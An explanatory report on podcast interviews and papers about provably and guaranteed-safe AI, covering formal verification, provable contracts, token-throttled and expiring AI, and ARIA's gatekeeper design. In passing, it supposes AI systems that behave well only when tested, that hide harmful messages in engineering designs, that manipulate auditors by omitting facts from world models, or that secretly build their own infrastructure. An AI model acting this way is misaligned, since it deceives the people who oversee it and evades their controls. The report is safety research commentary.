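# Gus Docker's Future of Life Institute Podcast interviews on provably safe and guaranteed-safe AI

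## The three interviews and the idea of proving AI safe

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its host and director, Gus Docker, studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and takes part in Denmark's effective altruism movement, according to the institute's short biography, *Gus Docker*. In three interviews spread over a little more than two years, Docker spoke with Steve Omohundro, David Dalrymple (widely known as "davidad") and Nora Ammann about the idea that engineers could make AI safe by mathematical proof.

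The Omohundro interview came out on 6 October 2023 and runs for two hours and three minutes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), it starts from a paper that Omohundro wrote with Max Tegmark, the institute's president. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) The two propose, among other things, "provable contracts", which are rules built into a device or program, with a proof that it acts only when those rules allow.

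Dalrymple's episode, *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025), followed on 9 January 2025 and lasts an hour and forty minutes. Dalrymple was then directing Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only within verified limits. Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, appeared on 7 January 2026 in *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), after ARIA had changed the programme's course. According to the Future of Life Institute's chapter list, about twelve of that episode's eighty minutes cover formal specifications and guarantees. Much of the rest covers cyber defence, AI-assisted bargaining and competition between AI developers.

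The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, has a stake in the subject. It makes grants, runs educational work and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union over catastrophic risks. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, recalled on the podcast AXRP (2025) that Tegmark helped to start it about a decade ago. Tegmark and all three guests also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which gave this line of research its common vocabulary. So all three interviews are with advocates, and the first concerns a paper by Tegmark, FLI's president. This doesn't count against the idea, but the most sustained criticism has to come from elsewhere. Dalrymple's position has since shifted. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described his former self as "the most formal-verification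 of the formal-verification guys".

FLI's pages for the three episodes have short descriptions and timed chapter lists, but no transcripts. A chapter title shows that a subject came up, but not who raised it or what either speaker concluded, so this report has to take the guests' answers from their own papers and from interviews they gave elsewhere.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a precisely stated requirement. A program of two lines is enough to show how this works. It takes a whole number x and should return the number without its sign, so that both 7 and −7 give 7:

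```
if x < 0, return −x
otherwise, return x
```

The requirement is that the result never falls below zero. A tester runs the program on 7, −7, 0 and a few thousand other numbers, and it passes each test. A proof considers two cases instead. If the input x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive. If x is zero or more, the program returns it unchanged. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the requirement holds for all of them, including those that nobody will ever try.

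The argument is correct, but the program can still fail on a real computer. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest of these has no positive counterpart in the range, and in a language such as Java, negating it returns the same negative number. Only this one input in about 4.3 billion fails, so a tester who tries a million random inputs has roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it. Someone who attempts the proof for 32-bit arithmetic finds it immediately, because the step "−x is positive" is false for that number. If the programmer adds a line that returns 2,147,483,647 in this case, the proof has three cases and covers all 4.3 billion inputs.

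A program this small could be tested on every possible input, but one that takes two 32-bit inputs has about 18 quintillion possible input combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. The length of a proof depends much more on how the program is built than on the number of possible inputs. Nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, because a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

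The failed version also shows why the definition includes the words "as modelled". The logic of the original proof was correct, but the proof was about ideal whole numbers, and the computer used a different arithmetic.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

The requirement in the example relates an input to an output. Concern about AI is mostly about outcomes: whether a person comes to harm after the system has acted. To prove anything about outcomes, one needs a description of what actions lead to. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore define guaranteed-safe AI by three components:

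- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** establishes whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

A simplified self-driving car shows how the world model, specification and verifier fit together. A car moving at v metres per second and braking at a metres per second squared needs v²/2a metres to stop. The world model contains this formula and the assumption that the brakes always deliver at least 4 metres per second squared. The specification is that the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle. The verifier must show that the control program keeps v²/2a below the distance to the obstacle in every situation the model allows. At 20 metres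 per second (72 km/h), the car needs 50 clear metres ahead.

The strongest guarantee the definition allows is a strict proof for all inputs. The verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or give an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as computing power grows. Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of including too much, and collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

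By contrast, developers usually try to make an AI model safe by training it on examples and feedback until it mostly behaves well, then having testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and fixing what they find. This catches real faults, but a failed search for faults is weak evidence that none exist. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. Good test results also become unreliable when conditions change. A million miles without an intervention suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the trial. They may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A harder problem is that a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

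In the guaranteed-safe approach, it doesn't matter how the system came to behave as it does. The verifier can approve a neural network that nobody understands, or only its individual outputs, if the proof succeeds. To support the demand for such rigour, the paper cites the safety record of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for quantitative engineering but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge builders achieved the improvement with theory, safety margins and inspection, without a theorem about every possible load.

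The paper ranks both world models and specifications by level. World models range from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is at level 1. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models verified as faithful simplifications of the laws of physics are at level 4. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much looser one of the people around it. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in any context. Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3, which is about where the braking example belongs.

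### Where the guarantee can fail

A specification can leave out a harm. A program that always returns 0 also satisfies "the result never falls below zero", but it is useless. The braking rule allows a car to stop so abruptly that the vehicle behind hits it. In a narrow setting engineers can find such gaps and add clauses, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that writing specifications is routine in the design of automatic controllers for drones and other machines. It is harder for more general systems. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and many facts about their circumstances, so the specification depends on a very detailed world model. They suggest using several specifications at once, or using a neural network to define a term such as "harm" inside a logical formula. Using a network makes the formula easier to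 write, but someone then has to establish that the network has learned the right concept.

The world model can also be wrong. On ice the car may brake at only 1 metre per second squared, and at 20 metres per second it then needs 200 metres to stop. The proof that 50 metres are enough remains valid, but the car hits the obstacle. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that the three components only move the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather the effort went into working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification deduces guarantees from completely specified rules and symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not come in that form.

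Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is to build the uncertainty into the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a guarantee of about 99.9%, while one in a thousand gives about 37%. Where nobody can state the odds, the model can allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier must check all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human beings, because a model of them is unlikely to be both accurate and legible. The same approach works for the brakes, but a car that must always be able to stop within 50 metres, even on ice, would be limited to 10 metres per second (36 km/h) all year.

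They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. That seems right, but it shows only that some accurate model is possible, perhaps inside the AI, not that people could read or audit it. Their last reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This is the best of the replies, because it gives critics a list of claims to check instead of a vague worry. It does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, however, because somebody still has to do the checking, and a proof improves on testing only where its written assumptions are safer than the tester's assumption that the future will resemble the trial.

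Finally, a proof may take more work than is practical. The proof for the program above only has to cover two or three cases, while one for a car that steers by camera has to cover a large neural network and every image the camera might deliver. Chip designers have long used formal methods, but they tend to prove single components correct and rely on randomised simulation for the whole chip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that proofs are often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and expected AI to greatly reduce the work. Where a full proof still takes too much work, they would accept a proof that the probability of failure is below some limit.

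Making proofs easier to produce would not remove every obstacle of this kind. Under strict mathematical definitions, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds a tension between an AI system being safe, being trusted and matching human capabilities. The result does not rule out achieving all three under looser definitions, which the paper says could still be useful in many practical applications.

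## Steve Omohundro, October 2023: building only systems that are proved safe

The paper behind the first interview, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), came out a month before the episode. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that controlling AGI through mathematical proof will soon be technically feasible, and that it is the only way to guarantee safety. The second claim is much stronger, and the argument for it has four premises.

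The first premise is that safety has to hold against a hostile AI. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the usual training on human feedback valuable but inadequate, because anyone can alter an openly released model. They mention an anonymous hacker who turned one into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity. The second premise is that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Such actions depend on laboratories, chips, drones and computer networks, which people could build differently.

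Third, even a superintelligence can't prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. It can't find two even numbers with an odd sum or build a perpetual motion machine. This is true, but the two examples hold for different reasons. The first follows from the definition of an even number. The second follows from laws of physics that people learned by experiment, and applying such laws to a particular device also requires an accurate description of it. The paper's phrase "provably physically impossible" doesn't distinguish these two kinds of impossibility, and most of the later dispute is about the difference.

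The last premise is that a system that cannot be proved safe must have a flaw. It relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true wherever a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, since computers have finitely many states, either a safety property has a proof or there is some way to violate it. A powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

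In principle, one could check a finite machine by listing every state it can reach. If every state is safe, the list is a proof of safety, and if not, the list contains a violation. But the list may be too long for anyone to write. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a system can be safe even if nobody ever proves it, and it can have a flaw that no attacker ever finds. Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this. They allow that infrastructure might be safe without explicit proofs, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. On this reading, proof is the only way to be sure that a system is safe, which is a weaker claim, and easier to defend, than saying that only proven systems are safe.

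### From a rule to a machine that enforces it

For software, the mechanism is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. The computer checks the proof first and doesn't run the program if the proof fails. Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want much more ambitious specifications, with AI writing both the program and the proof. The computer can record which proofs it has checked, so each program needs only one check.

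A provable contract applies the same idea to physical actions. Secure hardware inside the device checks every request against the rule. A "meta-contract" sets the conditions for changing the rule, such as a vote.

One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro want provable contracts to block the plan at every stage, including the DNA synthesis machine. Omohundro explained this stage further in 2024, in an online exchange with Andrew Dickson. The rule could be that the machine makes a sequence only if a governing body has signed it as safe. Enforcement would then go roughly like this:

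1. The governing body reviews a sequence and uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for it. Changing a single letter of the sequence makes the signature invalid.
2. A customer sends the sequence and signature to the machine. Its secure chip checks that they match, and only then starts the synthesis.
3. A proof, which the manufacturer supplies and anyone can check, establishes that the control logic offers no route to synthesis around the signature check.
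4. If someone opens the case to bypass the chip, sensors for temperature, electromagnetic fields, acceleration or pressure detect it, and the chip erases its cryptographic keys. If the machine can't run without those keys, the intruder is left with a useless machine.

The governing body makes the biological judgement, so no step requires a theorem about viruses. The body can still sign a dangerous sequence by mistake. According to the paper, the tamper protection also has a drawback, because an attacker who only wants to stop the machine can do so by setting off the sensors.

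The same hardware could restrict AI itself. A "mortal" AI has an expiry date, after which chips with a secure clock will not run it. A "throttled" AI runs on chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue the tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut the AI down by no longer issuing them. Under least privilege, a program gets only the information and resources it needs for its task, so a program that sorts invoices could read them but not send email. It is difficult to define what a program needs, and the paper leaves open whether this principle can become a formal specification.

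Whoever issues the tokens has power over every AI system that depends on them, and the Future of Life Institute's chapter list for the interview includes "Risks of totalitarianism". Tegmark and Omohundro give a partial answer in their paper. They don't want small groups of people to control dangerous systems, partly because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail those people, and they propose voting rules for changing contracts. In the 2024 exchange, Omohundro added that sensors could come with a proof that they transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, which would allow inspection without general surveillance. But he also wrote that his long-term designs require all AIs to operate "under a single proven infrastructure".

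This doesn't remove the worry. Secure hardware enforces an oppressive rule as reliably as a good one. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it an advantage that compliance no longer depends on fear of a court, but a court can also hear an appeal or excuse a breach. A voting rule protects people only if whoever writes the first contract is willing to share control.

### Formalizing safety, and proofs about language models

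Nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formula, but Tegmark and Omohundro say work can start with requirements that are much easier to state, especially in cybersecurity. Their example is the requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

Even this requirement leaves a gap, which another of their examples happens to illustrate. They write that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch computer that accepts only that code satisfies the rule about valid credentials, even though anyone could guess it. Still, a proof of the rule would exclude a large class of break-ins, so the reply is a good reason to begin. It offers much less support for the paper's larger promise of an AGI that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", because nobody has yet made those requirements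 precise.

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily, and they expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. Networks learn well because training can improve them by many small adjustments, which is hard to do with ordinary program code. This advantage no longer matters once training is over. An AI could then rewrite what the network has learned as ordinary code and prove the code correct.

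In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which a network had learned to add numbers from examples. The researchers used an automated method to extract a Python program that did the same, then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers, including those outside the training set. The whole procedure has therefore worked at least once, but on a task with a one-line specification. No such specification exists for good medical advice or for most of what people want from a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro also caution that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code may already have to be an AGI, which some researchers think would be too late.

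The other option is to leave the network as it is and demand a proof for each program, design or action it proposes. Omohundro leaned towards this in a 2024 exchange. When a participant asked whether anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe, he said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. That goal is more modest and more plausible than provably safe AGI, but it doesn't cover an AI that secretly builds its own infrastructure, a problem he called "potentially huge".

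### Why a proof from an untrusted AI is usable

The plan depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions by hand, but checking the answer "83 times 97" takes one multiplication.

The same is true of proofs, on a far larger scale. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so Tegmark and Omohundro describe proving as a search problem. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much shorter. If a proof of length 2n takes 2²ⁿ attempts to find, finding two halves separately takes only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion. The hard part is finding a good place to split, and they expected language models to be good at that. Checking a proof is much simpler. A checker for Metamath,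 a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

A hostile or incompetent AI can submit a false proof, which the checker rejects, or submit nothing. If it submits a valid proof, the theorem is true whatever the AI's intentions or ability. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. People then need to understand only the checker and the specification, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker, and would keep people in charge of the specification.

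A hostile AI could still look for a harmful design that satisfies the specification. Omohundro had suggested in the exchange that engineers' rules for safe bridges could become formal statements, so that an AI could prove its design follows them. Another participant objected that those rules assume the engineer wants the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow them all. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. In his view, a specification has to cover every action open to a defined class of attackers, which makes it much harder to write than a building code.

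### Machine proofs since 2023

In 2023, the argument that machines could produce proofs easily rested largely on a trend. Tegmark and Omohundro cited an OpenAI system from 2020 that proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems and a Meta system from 2022 that proved 82.6%. They admitted that fully automated software verification did not yet exist, but hoped it would come soon. They answered the objection that it would take decades by saying that most researchers had recently made the same prediction about abilities GPT-4 already had.

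They were right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. Mathematicians had been working on the same task in a multi-year project since 2024.

The results for software bear more directly on Omohundro's proposal. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, began from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации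 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Each specification covers every possible input up to 64 megabytes, rather than the sample a fuzz test tries. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude's proofs, written for the proof checker Rocq, total about 180 million lines. A binary with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, which few human teams would attempt. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

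The theorems are narrow. They cover 239 test entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and establish only that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The program could still give wrong answers. The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a comparatively simple processor design. Eight days after Anthropic's publication, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about an entire program for x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common. Experts guided the AI models in that project. Both projects verified the machine code itself, so a faulty compiler (the software that translates source code into machine code) can't invalidate the result.

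As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic developer who had Claude formalize one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet enough to establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but the point holds, and Anthropic's project is an example. Fuzz tests supplied ready-made specifications for "does not crash", but there is no comparable stock of tests for "does not help a terrorist".

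### The proof and the physical device

Dickson's strongest objection is that a proof applies to a model of a device, not to the physical device, so AI that writes better proofs does not answer it. He points to the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the computer, but their proofs did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the same computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

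Dickson applies this to DNA synthesis. First, proving that a new sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Second, even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer can't easily tell whether their machine matches it or has a hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Dickson concludes that a guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

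Omohundro responds to the biological point with the signature scheme. If nobody can tell which sequences are safe, the machine should make only those that a responsible body has approved. This answers the objection as Dickson states it, because the proof no longer has to cover biology. But the proof then guarantees that the machine makes no unsigned DNA, rather than no dangerous DNA.

To the general point about models, Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have precise models built on it. He gave the example of a mass on a spring to show that a proof doesn't require simulating every future moment. The mass's energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant, and the first term is never negative, so its distance x from the rest position can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness k of 200 newtons per metre and an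 energy of one joule, the mass stays within 10 centimetres of the rest position forever.

The proof covers an ideal spring, however. A real one weakens with age, and someone may push the mass. Omohundro himself brought up Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly reads certain memory cells until neighbouring cells change their contents. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. He would model the electrical behaviour of memory chips properly and have AI rewrite programs so that they never produce the dangerous access patterns. That is sensible, but somebody had to discover Rowhammer before anyone could include it in a model. An AI that proves theorems about the old model will not discover it, however easily it produces proofs.

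To establish that the device matches its description, Omohundro relies on tamper sensors and trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had listed reliable sensors and a general framework for provably compliant hardware as unsolved research problems. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are about software and solve neither problem. In the exchange, Omohundro also conceded that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures". He wrote that engineers can put accurate limits on how likely failures are, contain the damage and make failures harder for an attacker to trigger. This is a reasonable aim for a power grid or a DNA synthesizer, but adopting it means giving up the original claim that breaking the contract would be physically impossible.

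## David Dalrymple, January 2025: an AI that acts only within verified limits

Omohundro wanted to build proofs into devices all over the world, while Dalrymple planned to start with a single application, such as running an electricity grid. An AI agent would run the application, and a gatekeeper would let the agent act only within limits that a proof supports. Dalrymple first set out this plan eleven months before the interview in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of the ARIA programme. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A comment on the forum post *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* gives roughly the same sum, $74 million over four years.

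Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a common reason for dismissing the idea. The "scaffolding" area was meant to show that people can formally specify what safety means in the real world. It would develop a mathematical language for world models and specifications, software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians use it, and a proof checker. The "machine learning" area was meant to show that an AI with provable safety could compete, by training a controller that has a verified safety limit and still outperforms uncertified ones in simulation. The "applications" area was meant to show that businesses wouldn't simply buy ordinary AI instead, by getting at least one organisation to use such a system in its daily operations.

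Dalrymple wanted the scaffolding to be open to everyone, but he wanted the machine learning work done under strict security. A method that makes AI reliably follow any specification can also make it follow a harmful one, and he expected success to "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as prevent accidents. ARIA abandoned parts of this plan after he spoke to Docker.

### From a model of the grid to a permitted action

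Dalrymple calls the gatekeeper an AI, but it is closer to a workflow in which people and several adapted copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models available) do different jobs. For an electricity grid, it would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers and an AI assistant build the world model. The assistant extracts data from spreadsheets, technical drawings and sensor records, and proposes equations. The engineers audit the result, so they must be able to read it.
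2. The people affected agree on a safety specification, and the assistant helps to turn it into a formula. It might limit the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A blackout that would have happened anyway then doesn't count against the AI.
3. A training process turns a frontier model into a specialised controller that is easier to verify. When verification fails, the verifier's counterexamples become new training material.
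4. Another adapted model searches for a proof that the controller respects the limit, and the proof checker confirms it.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares sensor readings with the world model. A more cautious backup controller takes over when verification fails.

The verifier can approve the whole controller in advance or, if it is fast enough, check each action as the controller proposes it. In an invented example of the second option, a small grid has 1,000 megawatts of generation. In the world model, demand over the next hour could be anything up to 900 megawatts, with no probabilities assigned within that range. The largest generator supplies 80 megawatts and has a 0.5% chance of failing within the hour. The specification allows the AI at most a 0.01% chance of causing a shortage.

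To save fuel, the controller proposes switching off a 50-megawatt gas plant. That would leave 950 megawatts, or 870 if the largest generator fails, which may not be enough. The chance of a shortage could be 0.5%, so the gatekeeper refuses. The controller proposes switching off a 15-megawatt plant instead. That would leave 985 megawatts, or 905 after the failure, so a shortage would require at least two generators to fail. If the model estimates that chance at 0.005%, the gatekeeper permits the action.

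Over a year the controller makes thousands of such decisions, and nobody can list every sequence of events that might follow. One kind of certificate that Dalrymple mentions, the supermartingale, removes the need for such a list by using what is in effect a danger score. The proof must show that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and that the next step never raises it on average. If the score starts at 0.0001, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.01%. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and takes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000, because a higher chance would make the average result better than £1. The verifier only has to check a rule about single steps to establish the limit on the whole future.

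### Most of the remaining risk is in the model

The certificate's limit on the probability of harm, ε, applies only if the world model is right. If the probability that the model is wrong is δ, the total probability of harm is at most ε + δ, because harm can occur while the model is right, with a probability of at most ε, or while it is wrong, with a probability of at most δ.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ε is 0.01% and δ is 1%. The chance of harm is then at most 1.01%, and about 99% of that limit comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Making ε a hundred times smaller would lower the limit only to 1.0001%, while halving δ would lower it to 0.51%. In the grid example, the model might leave out some new rooftop solar panels. When a cloud passes over them, demand on the grid reaches 910 megawatts. The proof that 905 megawatts are enough after one failure is still valid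 for the model, but a failure would leave the real grid 5 megawatts short.

The monitor can therefore lower the limit far more than any better proof could. If it detects nine out of ten model errors early enough for a safe backup to take over, the limit in the example falls from 1.01% to 0.11%. But neither the 1% nor the nine out of ten comes from the proof. Engineers would have to estimate both, for instance by testing the model's predictions against years of grid records.

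*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the idea of waiting for a proof that a superintelligence will be good, because people may be wrong about how the world works. This objection applies less to Dalrymple's plan, because a model of a grid leaves out most of the world and engineers can check the model against measurements every day.

### Trusting a system that AI helped to build

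According to the Future of Life Institute's list, three consecutive chapters of the interview, 25 minutes in all, are titled "Can we trust Safeguarded AIs?", "Formalizing more of the world" and "The performance cost of verified AI". Dalrymple's programme document covers all three subjects, as do two long forum discussions of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, in which some of the paper's supporters answered sceptics.

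Nobody needs to trust the AI that writes the proofs, because the checker rejects bad ones. But if the AI that helps write the world model leaves something out, by mistake or on purpose, the checker will accept a valid proof about an inaccurate model of the grid. Dalrymple relies on people to find such errors, with software that would let them review every change to the model, examine sample scenarios and search for weaknesses. It is unclear how well this would work for a model of a whole country's grid, especially if the AI is more capable than the people who audit its work.

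In the forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a supporter raised the possibility that a malicious AI might design a machine that provably meets the specification, but hide a harmful message to its readers in irrelevant details of the design. The supporter expected that training the AI to avoid needless complexity would reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and that the argument amounted to "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe". The critic is right that a training penalty is not a guarantee. This matters more for an AI that writes engineering designs for people to read than for a controller that can only switch power plants on and off, which has little room for hidden messages.

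### How much of the world can be formalized

Dalrymple's main answer is to choose the application carefully. Scientists should already understand the field, measurements should be available, and small differences at the start shouldn't make the outcome unpredictable. The problem should be hard because there are "just a lot of moving parts". Besides electricity grids, he lists supply chains, mobile phone networks and clinical trials.

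The programme would create a general language in which people and AI can write new models and connect them, rather than a fixed catalogue of everything in the world. A model of an epidemic could then feed into a model of the grid, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. The language would also have to express uncertainty, both as known odds, such as the generator's 0.5% chance of failure, and as ranges without odds, such as demand of up to 900 megawatts.

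Many uses of AI don't meet these conditions. A critic in the forum discussion asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving them insane. The supporter did not offer one, and replied that highly capable AI systems should not influence people's minds at all, except through the results of agreed tasks, until researchers have solved the much harder problem of giving AI human values. They argued that enormous economic growth is possible without general-purpose chatbots, for example with robots that install solar panels, harm no animals and talk to people only from a strict script. This position is consistent, but it means that the plan offers no way to make a chatbot safe.

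The same critic expected cautious specifications to lead to paralysis, and the supporter agreed that the approach would most likely fail by producing an AI that does nothing. The grid example includes a mild case of this, in which the gatekeeper refused to switch off the 50-megawatt plant although the largest generator would have kept running 199 times out of 200.

In another discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a sceptic said the plan for a world model was very likely "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. If an AI writes software, for example, the world model must distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw, or the gatekeeper has to block all code. The sceptic thought that making this distinction would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

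Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, answered that a model needs to predict only what the specification mentions. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without modelling its users. The sceptic replied that conventional tools already cover such cases, and asked what a world model would let people verify that these tools can't. Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and thought AI might make one possible before long. Researchers could simulate so little of even a single cell in 2022 that his suggestion is more a hope than an answer to the question.

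The AI-written software proofs of 2026 support both of them. The proofs show that an AI can rule out whole classes of security flaws without a model of everything, as Skalse argued. But the AI used conventional verification tools, and the proofs don't cover the physical world.

Skalse's chess example is more persuasive. Suppose someone wants to be sure that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Human testers can try only some of the possible attacks. A second network could learn the rules of chess, which is much easier than learning to play well, and statistical tests could estimate how often it gets them wrong. A verifier could then search every line of play under the learned rules. The guarantee would be much stronger than the testers' result, though not absolute, because the program might exploit an error in the learned rules. If a real game contradicted those rules,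 the operators could stop the program.

The argument works for chess because the rules are much simpler than good play. It probably also works for a power grid, since the physics of generators and cables is simpler than the best strategy for running them. It does not work for a conversation, because the AI's surroundings then include a human mind.

### What verification costs

A verified system can lose performance in several ways. It can't take actions that are probably safe but that nobody can prove safe, and its backup controller is designed for reliability over performance. Training a network to be easier to verify may also make it less capable. Dalrymple still aimed for a controller that improves on existing operations in both performance and robustness. That is plausible for a grid that people now run with older software, but such a controller might not match an unrestricted AI at the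 same task.

Dalrymple wanted rival developers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period was over, and he accepted that much of AI's value would be lost in the meantime. He thought they might agree if that period lasted less than 15 years and the verified systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during it.

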